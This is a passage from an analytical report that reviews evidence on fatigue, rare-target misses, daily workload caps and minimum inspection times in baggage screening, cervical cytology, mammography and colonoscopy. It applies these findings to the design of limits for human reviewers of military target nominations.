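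Within the long sessions, detection fell over time when the pace was fast, but not reliably when it was slow or average. At every pace, screeners decided a little faster and sent slightly fewer bags for a hand search the longer they had been working. Buser and colleagues read this as a way of saving effort, following Rubinstein's theory that tired searchers change their strategy before they lose any ability. They could not confirm it because they did not know which of the rejected bags were harmless.

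These studies do not support twenty minutes as the point when screeners begin to miss more threats. None of the researchers found such a point within the first hour at an ordinary pace, and at a fast pace the decline in Australia began well before twenty minutes. Buser and colleagues suggest allowing sessions of thirty to forty minutes if other airports get similar results. On average, their screeners said that the work became difficult after about 39 minutes and that the ideal session was about 32 minutes.

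For target review, a limit that shortened as the pace rose would fit this evidence better than a fixed one. At the airport in the field study the gain would have been small, since only 15% of images came at a fast pace, but a targeting cell in the first days of an air campaign might work at its fastest pace for most of a shift. In the field study, differences between people accounted for about five and a half times as much of the variation in detection as session length, pace, date and time of day combined. Choosing reviewers well, or letting each one stop when they need to, might therefore improve accuracy more than any single limit set by regulation.

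### Missing what is rare

Even a fresh screener can miss a threat because threats are so rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, somewhat like the contents of a suitcase on an X-ray screen. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. At the lower rate, they were also much quicker to answer that there was no tool.

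That speed suggested that people who have pressed the "no" button a hundred times in a row may press it again just as they notice the target. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, which eliminated many of the misses. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people still often missed some kinds of rare target when they could correct themselves. Schneier, in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes the abstract of another experiment, in which 98% of the simulated bags contained a target. Haste alone should have made people rush the "yes" answer they nearly always gave, but they did not answer any faster, and they made more false alarms. The more likely cause is the response criterion, meaning that people want more evidence for an answer that is seldom right.

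Professional screeners are also affected by how often threats appear. The 71 screeners in the Oslo experiment had lower rates of both hits and false alarms when an eighth of the bags contained a prohibited item than when half did. They knew the proportion in advance, but their criterion for reporting an item still shifted during the first twenty minutes, so the bags they saw seem to have influenced them more than the instructions did. It shifted in the same way in both groups, so the ten-minute breaks did not prevent the shift. In an American experiment, newly trained airport officers also found a smaller share of the threats when 5% or less of the bags contained one than when half did.

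In the Oslo data, the equal-spread assumption behind d', already doubtful for target nominations, was wrong for baggage. The evidence varied about one and a half times as much among bags with threats as among harmless ones (the spread for harmless bags was 0.65 times the spread for bags with threats, with a margin of error from 0.41 to 0.89). As a result, d' came out higher when threats were rare, as if the screeners had become faster and better at their job while finding fewer threats. The researchers thought this implausible and switched to a version of the score that allows for unequal spreads.

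An auditor of target reviewers could make the same mistake. The earlier reviewer, with a d' of 2, stops 84% of wrong nominations and 16% of sound ones. As wrong nominations become rarer, the reviewer grows more reluctant to object and stops only 5% of the sound ones. If the spreads differ as they did for baggage, the reviewer now stops 72% of the wrong ones. The standard formula gives a d' of 2.2, so the reviewer appears to have improved, even though 28 of every 100 wrong nominations now get through, up from 16.

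The rarity of each kind of threat also affects how often people miss it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search X-ray images of luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but for the thirty items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, the rate was only 27%. These figures come from *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which uses millions of searches, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the players were not professionals, and the rarest items may also have been the least familiar.

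The effect is smaller when people can take back an answer. A targeting screen could easily allow this by holding each approval for a few seconds before passing it on. A short spell in which threats are common also reduces the effect. The American officers first searched three sets of bags with few threats and no feedback, then a set in which half of the bags held a threat and they learned the result each time, and then a final set with few threats. They did better in the final set than in the first three and were more willing to report a threat. Some of that gain may come from practice, but practice would not obviously make people more willing to report a threat, so the burst of threats probably contributed.

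People who watch video also seem to miss a smaller share of threats when threats are more frequent. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes an experiment that simulated surveillance with several cameras. Participants missed about 45% of threats when two appeared in two hours, and 25% when threats came more often.

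### Rarer errors in target review

Wolfe's two conditions suggest roughly how much more likely a reviewer is to miss a wrong nomination once better software has made such nominations rare, although no army would knowingly use software that was wrong half the time. If 500 of 1,000 nominations were wrong, a reviewer who missed 7% of the wrong ones would approve 35 of them. If only 10 were wrong, a reviewer who missed 30% would approve 3.

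Better software still reduces wrong approvals despite the prevalence effect, but the reviewer stops 70% of the errors instead of 93%. A commander who had tested the reviewer on an exercise in which half the folders were faulty would expect fewer than one wrong approval in the thousand and would get three. If the improved software led the force to approve about twelve times as many nominations, the number of wrong approvals would return to 35.

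When errors are rare, reviewers can come to want more evidence before they object. Breaks and shorter shifts would not change this much, because it can happen to reviewers who are not tired. Wanting more evidence is reasonable, at least if a mistaken objection is as bad as a mistaken approval, since most objections are mistaken when errors are rare. But approving a strike on the wrong house is much worse than delaying a sound one, so a reviewer should be readier to object than the error rate alone would suggest. Reviewers learn the error rate from their daily work but rarely learn from it how serious a miss is.

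The figures for very rare items may be more troubling for targeting. Suppose 2% of nominations are wrong, and the errors are spread evenly over twenty kinds, such as an outdated address, two men with the same name, or a clinic that has moved into a former barracks. Each kind would appear once in a thousand nominations, rare enough to be among the items that players of the game usually missed. A reviewer could have a respectable average by catching the familiar mistakes and still overlook most of the unusual ones.

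## Daily slide limits in cervical screening and batch reading of mammograms

US federal regulations cap the number of cervical screening slides that one person may examine in a day. This is the closest civilian counterpart to a queue limit on target nominations. European airports, by contrast, limit how long a screener may look at images without a break, but not how many bags the screener judges in that time.

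In a cervical screening test, often called a Pap smear, a laboratory puts a sample of cells from the cervix on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a technician trained to recognise abnormal cells, searches the slide under a microscope for changes that could lead to cancer. Most slides are normal. When the cytotechnologist finds nothing, the laboratory usually reports a negative result without a second check, so a missed abnormality may not be found until the woman's next test, or until she has cancer.

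### The origin of the 100-slide limit

In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* published reports by Walter Bogdanich about women whose laboratories had missed signs of cervical cancer. Birdsong (2012), in *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices*, a presentation to a federal advisory committee, reports that people in some of those laboratories were reading about 200 slides a day or more. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, quotes a November 1987 headline about "Cut-rate Pap mills" whose screeners had an "incentive to rush".

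Laboratories often paid staff by the specimen, which gave them an incentive to read more. The Los Angeles Times' *Tarzana Lab to Lose Medi-Cal, Medicare for Cancer Tests* (1989) reported that people in some laboratories read four times as many specimens as experts recommended. Central Pathology, which was under federal investigation, handled about 2,600 tests a day. Its spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that full-time staff had to read 100 slides a day, and that some read more because the company paid an extra dollar a slide.

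Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988. The Heritage Foundation's *Cutting Red Tape on Clinical Labs*, which argues for deregulation, calls the press reports naive and sometimes sensational. Reporters probably chose the worst laboratories, but Central Pathology's spokesman confirmed its daily requirement.

Under the regulations that followed in 1993, a person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, counting every laboratory they work for, and must take at least eight hours to do it. Someone who examines slides for four hours may read only 50. This limits the average pace to 12.5 slides an hour, or 4.8 minutes per slide, in theory even for someone who reads very few.

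The laboratory's technical supervisor must also set a personal limit for each cytotechnologist, based on their performance, and review it every six months. Under the regulation, which Roberson (2012) reproduced in a comment to the same advisory committee, the maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories for the College of American Pathologists, estimated that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists had a personal limit equal to the legal maximum. If he was right, the personal limits barely reflected differences in ability.

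Birdsong writes that there was no robust data for the limit of 100 slides a day, "but clearly a limit was needed". PathologyOutlines, an online reference for pathologists, gives daily limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia, 32 in the United Kingdom and between 25 and 50 in Italy. In 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears* described a California bill that proposed limits of 80 slides a day and 19,000 a year. California now applies the daily limit of 80. New York State's Wadsworth Center (2026) proposed changes to its workload standard in August 2026, in a draft that contains both 80 and 100.

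Ann Moriarty, who chaired the College's cytopathology committee, told Paxton that workload limits were among the main reasons that screening improved after 1988. Their effect is hard to separate from that of other requirements, such as a second examination of 10% of negative slides. Compliance was uneven. Bredt had never seen a laboratory catch one of its own staff over the limit. Laboratories checked that nobody had read more than 100 slides, but often failed to adjust the limit for hours worked, and he found the violations with a calculator. The laboratory then had to re-examine every slide that the person had read that day.

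### When a machine chooses what to look at

In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans a slide and selects 22 small areas, called fields of view, by features such as the size and staining of the cell nuclei. If all 22 seem normal to the cytotechnologist, they can report the slide as negative without examining the rest, but if any seems abnormal, they must examine the whole slide. A similar machine, the FocalPoint GS, followed in 2008 and selects ten fields.

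The FDA doubled the daily limit to 200 slides for the ThinPrep machine and set it at 170 for the FocalPoint. Elsheikh (2012) reports in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force* that both figures came from manufacturers' trials in which nobody had read slides at that rate for a full day. In the ThinPrep trial, six of the eight cytotechnologists screened for an average of 4.2 to 6.1 hours a day, and the company scaled up their rates to eight hours. The highest average, 230 slides a day, came from someone who worked for little more than four hours. At the one site where people screened for nearly a full day, they averaged 109. Nobody in the FocalPoint trial worked for more than five hours a day. Elsheikh cites research in which most cytotechnologists became less accurate after about four hours, so their pace over half a day is a poor guide to how many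 slides they can safely read in a full day.

The new limits also did not make clear how to count a slide that needed a full examination. Federal inspectors and the College's inspectors counted differently until the FDA clarified the rule in July 2010. A slide counts as half if the cytotechnologist looks only at the selected fields, as one if they examine all of it without the machine, and as one and a half if they look at the fields and then at the whole slide. The limit is 100 slides counted this way.

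If a proportion f of machine-read slides needs a full examination, the average slide counts as 0.5 + f, and the cytotechnologist may read 100/(0.5 + f) slides a day. The limit is 133 slides when a quarter need a full examination, and 189 when only 3% do, the lowest rate that Elsheikh found in the literature. So the clarification tightened the limit for laboratories that had allowed 200 slides regardless of how many needed a full examination. It also gave cytotechnologists a reason not to fully examine a doubtful slide, because each full examination uses as much of the allowance as reading two more slides only in the selected fields. Bredt told Paxton that some people in the field thought the count penalised staff for finding abnormalities.

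### Reading more slides a day

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, tested how fast people could read slides with the ThinPrep machine before they missed more abnormalities. Three cytotechnologists at an Indianapolis laboratory, with between 2.5 and 18.5 years of experience, did no other work for eight weeks and read 9,667 slides between them. They worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. In the last two weeks, the researchers asked each of them to try for about 15% more, but stressed that this was not a quota. Colleagues re-examined every slide.

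Elsheikh summarises a study by Levi and colleagues that used the same design on the FocalPoint machine, also with three cytotechnologists. The table compares the first and last phases of each study.

| | ThinPrep, usual pace | ThinPrep, fastest pace | FocalPoint, usual pace | FocalPoint, fastest pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides a day | 87.8 | 118.5 | 76.7 | 114.1 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
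| Slides examined in full | 25% | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 10.5% |

In the Indianapolis study, the share of abnormal slides that the cytotechnologists missed rose from 3.8% to 7.0% (from 11 slides to 21). With so few misses, chance could explain the rise (P = 0.08). Elsheikh and colleagues reached a stronger result by tripling both numbers, on the grounds that a second look finds only about 30% of missed cases. That may be a fair estimate of the true number of errors, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence, because the study still observed only 32 misses. The paper's tables are also inconsistent for the last phase. The three cytotechnologists' individual totals add up to 8.6% of slides reported as abnormal, not 8.3%, though the fall is still statistically reliable at 8.6%.

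The cytotechnologists seem to have become more reluctant to report a problem. Many borderline slides turn out to be harmless, and a test for human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancer, helps to show which are not. Among the slides they reported as borderline, the share that tested positive rose from 48% to 59%. If they had been missing borderline slides at random, that share should have stayed about the same, so they were probably leaving out the less convincing ones. They still found low-grade abnormalities, which are easier to recognise, about as often as before.

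In interviews afterwards, the three said they had set themselves quotas without being asked, and two had used a timer. They looked only at the 22 fields, treated doubtful changes as normal and stopped asking colleagues about difficult slides because it took too long. Sometimes they could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They felt guilty about thinking less about the patients, and said they could not work at that speed routinely.

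These were small, short studies without a comparison group. The Indianapolis cytotechnologists also knew that colleagues would check every slide, which may have made them less careful. But the legal limit would not have prevented what happened to them, because their fastest pace was about 83 slides a day on the 2010 count, and the limit for the 6.7 hours they spent screening was 84.

### Advice to stay below the limit

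In 2011 an American Society of Cytopathology task force chaired by Elsheikh recommended that a laboratory's average should not exceed 70 slides a day, using the 2010 counting method. In an example from Elsheikh (2015), a person reads 100 slides and examines 20 of them in full. Those 20 count as one and a half slides each and the other 80 as half a slide each, for a total of 70. The Indianapolis cytotechnologists' usual pace was about 66 a day.

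The task force estimated that the old limit of 200 slides in eight hours allowed 144 seconds for each slide. Handling the slide takes about 48 seconds and computer work another 43, which leaves 53 seconds for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds a field. At 100 slides a day, the time for the fields rises to 197 seconds.

Retrospective studies pointed to a similar range. Renshaw and colleagues reviewed research comparing the ThinPrep machine with examination by eye and found that people who used the machine detected more high-grade abnormalities when they read between 60 and 103 slides a day, counting each slide as one. Above 103, the advantage disappeared. For slides read entirely by eye, detection may begin to fall at as few as 30 a day, which would make the British and Italian limits look more sensible than the American one.

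The task force also recommended at most seven hours of screening a day, with breaks in which people do no other work. It recommended examining at least 15% of slides in full, or twice the share of slides that are abnormal, whichever is greater. The Indianapolis cytotechnologists had gained speed partly by examining fewer slides in full, which this minimum addresses and a cap on volume does not. However, a person can meet the minimum by glancing over slides that never needed a full examination.

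Few laboratories seem to have worked near the legal maximum. In a survey of 31 laboratories, no hospital laboratory averaged more than 100 machine-read slides a day, and 88% of the others averaged no more than 120. But few large commercial laboratories, where the pressure is probably greatest, took part. Moriarty told Paxton that when the first machine arrived, there were rumours that employers would make staff stay until they had read 200 slides. Hologic (2021) still warns in its labelling that the daily maximum is only an upper limit.

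### Reading mammograms in reverse order

The cytology studies changed how fast people worked but did not follow them through long sessions. English breast screening provides far more evidence on long sessions. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. A third reader or a group settles most disagreements. Readers set their own pace, take breaks when they like and read mammograms in batches of about 40 women.

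Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, expected readers to become less alert as they went through a batch. Two readers who viewed the mammograms in the same order would therefore be least alert for the same women. If one of them started at the other end, a fresh reader might catch a cancer that a tired one had missed. Earlier records suggested that this would find one more cancer in every 2,000 women.

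The trial covered 1,194,147 women, 360 readers and 46 screening centres. Software randomly assigned each batch to one of four reading orders: both readers forwards, both backwards, the first reader forwards and the second backwards, or the reverse. Readers knew their own order but not their colleague's.

Reversing the reading order made no difference. Screening found cancer in 0.88% of the women whose readers worked in opposite orders and 0.87% of the rest. Recall rates were 4.14% and 4.17%, and the readers disagreed equally often in both groups. The confidence interval for the difference in detection was −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which excludes the 0.05-point gain the researchers had hoped for. The result was the same at the 16 centres where the second reader could not see the first reader's decision.

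An arrangement that spreads out lapses of attention can help only if readers have such lapses, and the researchers found little sign of them. An individual reader was almost equally likely to detect a cancer in the first woman in a batch and in the fortieth, but readers recommended recall for 6.4% of women at the start of a batch and 4.6% at the fortieth position.

### Two hundred women without a break

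Forty mammograms take only 20 to 30 minutes to read, which may be too short for a decline to show. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) therefore used the trial's records to follow readers through the mammograms of as many as 200 women without a break of at least 20 minutes. Three years of follow-up allowed them to count cancers that screening had missed. They found no statistically significant fall in detection, even after more than two hours of reading, but recall rates and reading times kept falling.

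In a Norwegian study of 2.9 million readings, *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) found that readers caught a smaller share of cancers later in a batch. The first column of the table gives figures for the start of a session in England and for the tenth woman in a Norwegian batch.

| | Start of session | 100th woman | 200th woman |
|---|---|---|---|
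| England: women whom the reader would recall | 4.66% | 3.69% | 3.24% |
| England: average time per woman | 73.7 seconds | 60.6 seconds | 55.1 seconds |
| Norway: readings that wrongly raised suspicion | 5.4% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| Norway: share of cancers that the reader caught | 88.6% | 86.9% | 84.8% |

The English study was better protected against misleading patterns in the order of cases. In half the batches one reader worked backwards, so the researchers could check that women with harder mammograms were not simply coming first. In Norway, staff sometimes pointed out suspicious cases for early attention. Women whose mammograms were read individually, outside any batch, had more than ten times the average cancer rate. Backmann and colleagues left out the first three positions in each batch to reduce this problem, but may not have removed it. They also counted a cancer as missed only if the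 other reader caught it.

The two studies' results may agree more than their conclusions suggest. In England, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five further women, with a margin of error from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, that compounds to a fall of about 8%, and the data are consistent with anything from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. In Norway, readers detected 4.0 cancers per thousand readings at the tenth woman and 3.6 at the two-hundredth, a fall of about 10%. The English result is good evidence against a collapse in detection but does not rule out a modest loss.

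Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute the pattern to a shift in readers' response criterion. As a session goes on, readers stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they recall a woman, but their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue stays the same. English readers start with such a low threshold for recall that the recalls they stop making are mostly of women with very slight signs, few of whom have cancer.

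The formulas for d' show how small the loss could be. Suppose a reader begins by catching 81% of cancers and clearing 95.7% of healthy women, which gives a d' of about 2.6. The 81% is the share that English screening found of all cancers that appeared within three years, and it comes from pairs of readers, so it is only a stand-in for one reader's rate. If the reader later clears 96.5% of healthy women, as English readers did towards the end of long sessions, and d' stays the same, the share of cancers caught falls to 78%. Among a thousand women, about ten of them with cancer, the reader then recalls eight fewer healthy women and misses 0.3 more cancers. Even a study of a million women could easily fail to detect a loss of that size.

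Several features of the work may also have protected the readers. Like a bag or a target folder, a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, and readers choose their own breaks. They must read at least 5,000 cases a year, take an annual test on a set of images, and work in centres that hold monthly reviews of cancers found between screening rounds. Target reviewers may have none of these advantages except the image that stays in view. They are least likely to have the monthly reviews, from which readers learn what became of cases they passed.

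English readers became more willing to recall women again after a break. They recalled about 5% of women when they resumed after at least eight hours away, and about 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues consider the extra recalls harmful, because most are false alarms that cause anxiety and use up clinic time, so they recommend uninterrupted sessions of a length that readers choose. An army might prefer more breaks, because failing to stop a wrong nomination is the worse error. But the English readers did not find detectably more cancers when they recalled more women, so breaks might lead target reviewers to object more often without stopping many more wrong nominations.

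### A daily cap on nominations

A cap of 100 nominations a day would stop the most extreme workloads, but a reviewer who spent twenty seconds on each could finish the day's allowance in 33 minutes. The American limit on cervical slides prevents this by scaling the allowance to the hours worked. Under a limit of 12.5 nominations an hour, a reviewer who spent twenty seconds on each would be working about fourteen times too fast. Targeting software could enforce such a limit more reliably than a laboratory that keeps paper records, because it can time every decision.

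An hourly limit controls only the average pace. A reviewer could approve eleven nominations in a few seconds each, leave the twelfth folder open for most of an hour and stay within the limit. To protect the quality of each review, an army would need a further check, such as a second review of a tenth of approvals before any strike, much as American laboratories re-examine a tenth of negative slides.

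If a request for more information also used up part of a reviewer's allowance, as a full examination does in cervical screening, reviewers under pressure to clear the queue would have a reason to stop asking. It would be safer to reduce the allowance whenever a reviewer opened a case for closer study, without expecting them to make up the number later.

A cap also needs to account for how many nominations are wrong. Renshaw and Elsheikh proposed multiplying a cytotechnologist's daily slides by the share that are abnormal, since abnormal slides take more work. By that measure, people could safely read more slides as abnormalities became rarer. Birdsong points out that vaccination against human papillomavirus will make abnormal slides rarer, and that people may then miss a larger share of them, as they do in baggage screening. By the same reasoning, better targeting software could justify a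 higher cap even as reviewers became less likely to catch each remaining error.

The meaning of the cap will also change with the software. Hologic's newer Genius system replaces the microscope with digital images, and *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (2025) compares it with the machine the FDA approved in 2003. Each system raises the question of how much of a slide a person has examined when they look at the parts the software selected. The FDA took seven years to settle that question for the first machine. An army with a limit of 100 nominations would have to answer a similar question as soon as its software began to summarise the target folder, because a reviewer who read only the summary would have checked much less than the limit was designed for.

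## Minimum inspection time in colonoscopy

A daily cap on slides or nominations still lets a worker rush any one of them. A minimum time for each item addresses that problem. The best-studied example is probably colonoscopy, an examination of the large intestine, for which medical societies have set a standard inspection time.

The doctor pushes a flexible tube with a camera to the caecum, the far end of the large intestine, then inspects the lining for growths called polyps while pulling the tube back out. Staff or software record how long the pull back takes, called the withdrawal time. The doctor is looking above all for adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer. Doctors can usually remove a polyp on the spot, and a laboratory then reports whether it was an adenoma.

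Nobody knows how many adenomas a doctor overlooks or how many wrong nominations a target reviewer approves. Hospitals therefore compare doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* (Khader, Artoul et al., 2026) states that fewer patients develop cancer between examinations when their doctor has a higher rate.

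### Slow doctors and fast doctors

Barclay and colleagues (2006), in *Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy*, studied 7,882 colonoscopies performed by 12 experienced gastroenterologists in an Illinois practice. Their main comparison used the 2,053 people having a first colonoscopy for screening. When no polyps were removed, the doctors' withdrawal times ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes. Doctors who averaged six minutes or more found abnormal growths, mostly adenomas, in 28.3% of patients, while faster doctors found them in 11.8%. The six-minute threshold came from existing expert opinion on the minimum time for an adequate inspection.

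The study compared doctors who chose to go slowly with doctors who chose to go fast. A conscientious doctor takes longer because they wash away debris and check behind the folds of the intestine. Ordering a hasty colleague to take just as long would not pass on those habits. With only 12 doctors, one or two unusually good or poor ones could also account for much of the gap, however many patients each of them saw. Barclay and colleagues called their study preliminary.

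They did avoid another problem. Removing a polyp takes time, so an examination lasts longer when the doctor finds one, whatever the doctor's pace. Khader and colleagues show how much this can matter. In their records of 31,780 examinations at seven Israeli clinics in 2025, doctors found adenomas in 9% of the examinations that took less than six minutes and 38% of those that took more than ten. The researchers also measured each doctor's pace using only examinations where the doctor found no polyp and took no tissue. By that measure, detection rose by only about 1.5 percentage points for each extra minute, and by less beyond about seven minutes.

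### Ordering doctors to slow down

The Illinois group next tried a minimum withdrawal time of eight minutes in their own practice, along with a set technique for inspecting the lining. The target was two minutes for each segment of the intestine, according to NEJM Clinician. *Effect of a time-dependent colonoscopic withdrawal protocol on adenoma detection* (2008) reports on 2,325 screening examinations done this way. The share of patients found to have a growth rose from 23.5% to 34.7%. Doctors also found more advanced growths, those most likely to become cancer, though judging by the reported figures, more than half of the extra ones were less than a centimetre across.

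This was a before-and-after study with no comparison group, and the doctors changed their technique and pace at the same time. They also knew from their own earlier data how much the fast ones were probably missing, which alone may have made them look harder.

Sawhney and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of time alone in *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2008). An academic hospital asked all 42 of its endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, to spend at least seven minutes withdrawing the colonoscope. The study covered 23,910 colonoscopies. Compliance in examinations without a polyp removal or other treatment rose from 65% to almost 100%. Endoscopists found 0.48 polyps per examination at the start, and this rate did not rise reliably for polyps of any size.

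If time alone had produced the gap in Illinois, that number should have risen steeply. If examinations of seven minutes or more yielded 2.4 times as many polyps as shorter ones, the ratio between the slow and fast Illinois doctors, then lengthening every short examination to at least seven minutes would have raised the figure from 0.48 to about 0.60. Nearly 24,000 examinations should have been enough to detect a rise of that size.

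### Six minutes against nine

Later researchers randomly assigned patients to a longer or shorter withdrawal, so careful doctors could not end up mainly in the slow group. Zhao and colleagues randomized 1,027 patients this way in *Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (2022), using a timer to adjust the speed of withdrawal.

The Hospitalist reported a later trial by the same research group at 11 Chinese hospitals. Fifteen gastroenterologists examined each segment of the intestine twice in 733 people, once at a nine-minute pace and once at a six-minute pace, in random order. An adenoma counted as missed if only the second examination found it.

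| | Six minutes | Nine minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **2022 trial** | | |
| Patients with an adenoma | 27.1% | 36.6% |
| Patients with any polyp | 47.8% | 58.0% |
| Patients with an adenoma in the proximal colon | 11.9% | 21.4% |
| Patients with an adenoma, less experienced doctors | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| **Trial with two looks** | | |
| Patients with an adenoma | 33.5% | 42.3% |
| Adenomas that the first look missed | 36.6% | 14.5% |

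In the 2022 trial, the extra minutes probably helped doctors see adenomas they would otherwise have missed. If the extra time had only made them more willing to remove doubtful bumps, the share of patients with polyps but no adenoma should have risen, but it barely did, staying at about 21%.

In the trial with two looks, the miss rates need a correction. Patients whose first look was short had a longer second look, which would uncover more of the leftovers and so exaggerate the difference. Let p be the chance that a six-minute look finds a given adenoma and q the chance that a nine-minute look does, and suppose that the two looks succeed or fail independently. The measured miss rates are then:

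- six minutes first: (1 − p)q / (p + q − pq) = 36.6%
- nine minutes first: (1 − q)p / (p + q − pq) = 14.5%

Solving these gives p = 0.57 and q = 0.77, so a six-minute look misses about 43% of adenomas and a nine-minute look about 23%. The gap between the two miss rates shrinks only from 22 points to 20. Both rates are probably still too low, because both looks are likely to miss an adenoma in a hard-to-see place.

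The doctors necessarily knew which pace they were keeping, and one group ran both trials. Khader and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of three randomised trials that found a 23% relative gain in detection from nine minutes. In their own records, predicted detection rises from 18.5% for a doctor who averages five minutes to 22.3% for one who averages eight, a relative gain of about 21%. They measured pace only in examinations where the doctor found nothing.

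### The current standard

On 22 August 2024, the American College of Gastroenterology and the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE) released new quality standards, according to AJMC's *New Recommendations, Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy Released* (2024). The new minimum is eight minutes, up from six, and it applies to normal colonoscopies in people aged 45 or older, as a notice from ASGE explains. European and British guidelines have treated ten minutes or more as an aspiration, according to *Can Real-time Computer-Aided Detection Systems Diminish the Risk of Postcolonoscopy Colorectal Cancer?*

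The American figure is an average for each doctor, which makes it a looser rule than a minimum dwell time. A doctor can finish one examination in five minutes and still meet the standard by taking eleven over the next. The College describes withdrawal time as a process measure, which is easy to record and usually serves as a proxy for an outcome that is harder to measure (ACG (2024)).

Specialists who favour longer examinations are also wary of relying on time. Aasma Shaukat, a gastroenterologist, told ReachMD (2024) that "it's not really the time that's crucial". Ziad Gellad of Duke University told The Hospitalist that measuring withdrawal time is useful when a doctor's detection rate is too low, but "should not be a goal in and of itself". Only 20 of the 107 doctors whom Khader and colleagues compared averaged eight minutes in 2025.

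### Time as a sign of care and time as its cause

Longer inspection can be associated with higher detection for three reasons, and the studies differ in which of these could apply. This may explain why the failure of the seven-minute policy seems to contradict the randomised trials.

The slower Illinois doctors found growths 2.4 times as often as the faster ones, whereas three extra minutes in a randomised trial raised detection by about a quarter. The figures are not strictly comparable, because some of the slow doctors took far more than three extra minutes, but much of the Illinois gap probably arose because careful doctors also tend to be slow. A doctor's average pace is a weak predictor of their detection rate. Among 44 Israeli doctors who averaged between six and eight minutes, detection rates ran from 10.2% to 41.3%, and pace accounted for only 19% of the variation among all 107 doctors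 studied.

Khader and colleagues argue that differences between doctors do not explain the link, because the link became stronger when they compared each doctor's longer examinations with the same doctor's shorter ones. However, that comparison used the full recorded time, including time spent removing polyps.

*People can spend time without looking.* A doctor who has found nothing after five minutes can reach seven by lingering over a stretch already inspected. This would explain why polyp detection did not rise even though almost everyone obeyed the seven-minute policy, but it is only a guess about how those doctors used the time. The policy may also have helped a little. About a third of examinations were too short at the start, and if the extra time had raised the yield of those by 23%, the number of polyps per examination would have gone from 0.48 to about 0.51, a change small enough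 to miss easily.

*More time exposes more surface.* The intestine is a folded tube, and the camera sees only the part in front of it. With extra minutes, a doctor can wash the lining, inflate the tube, look behind a fold or re-examine a stretch. The trials fit this explanation well. In the 2022 trial, the gain in the proximal colon, where withdrawal begins, was as large as the gain overall. A timer that sets the speed of the whole withdrawal also makes idling harder than a rule about total time does.

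Rules for dividing inspection time among parts of the colon have less support. In *Segmental Withdrawal During Screening Colonoscopy Does Not Increase Adenoma Detection Rate*, Avalos, Jia and colleagues required some doctors to spend at least three or four minutes on the right side of the colon. Adenoma detection did not improve, but they acknowledge that with 311 patients in four groups they could easily have missed a real gain.

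### A fixed file on a screen

Longer inspection exposes parts of the colon hidden behind folds. This effect best explains the gains in the colonoscopy trials, but it carries over least to target review, because a still photograph in a target folder is fully visible from the start. A reviewer needs time to search the image and read the text, and a minimum shorter than that would be useless, but once a competent reviewer has read everything in the folder, extra time exposes nothing new.

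The link between care and slowness applies fully to target review, so an army that found its slower reviewers caught more errors could not conclude that a delay would improve the fast ones. Reviewers can also let the required time pass idly, which is probably easier at a desk, where they can think about something else while waiting for a button to unlock. A software delay alone, like those experimenters have tried on people who receive advice from AI, is more like the seven-minute policy than like the trials.

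Some folders contain material the reviewer has to open, such as a second video, older imagery of the same building or a list of nearby schools and clinics. Opening it is the closest equivalent to looking behind a fold in the colon. For these folders, requiring the reviewer to open the older imagery before approving would apply the colonoscopy evidence better than a minimum review time. A reviewer could still open a file and ignore it, much as a cytotechnologist can glance over a whole slide to meet a quota. A video at least sets a minimum time, because ninety seconds of footage takes ninety seconds to watch at normal speed.

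A minimum review time might help inexperienced reviewers most. In the 2022 trial, the less experienced doctors found adenomas in 23.5% of patients at six minutes, below the average for all doctors, and caught up with that average at nine. Khader and colleagues also describe research by Taghiakbari and colleagues, who used video recordings of 1,072 colonoscopies to measure inspection time without treatment time. Doctors with low detection rates gained between 1.2 and 3.4 percentage points for each extra minute of inspection, and those with high rates gained between 1.1 and 1.3. Taghiakbari and colleagues therefore argued for individual targets for inspection time. A force that took on many new reviewers at the start of a campaign might set them a longer minimum and shorten it as they passed tests with planted errors.

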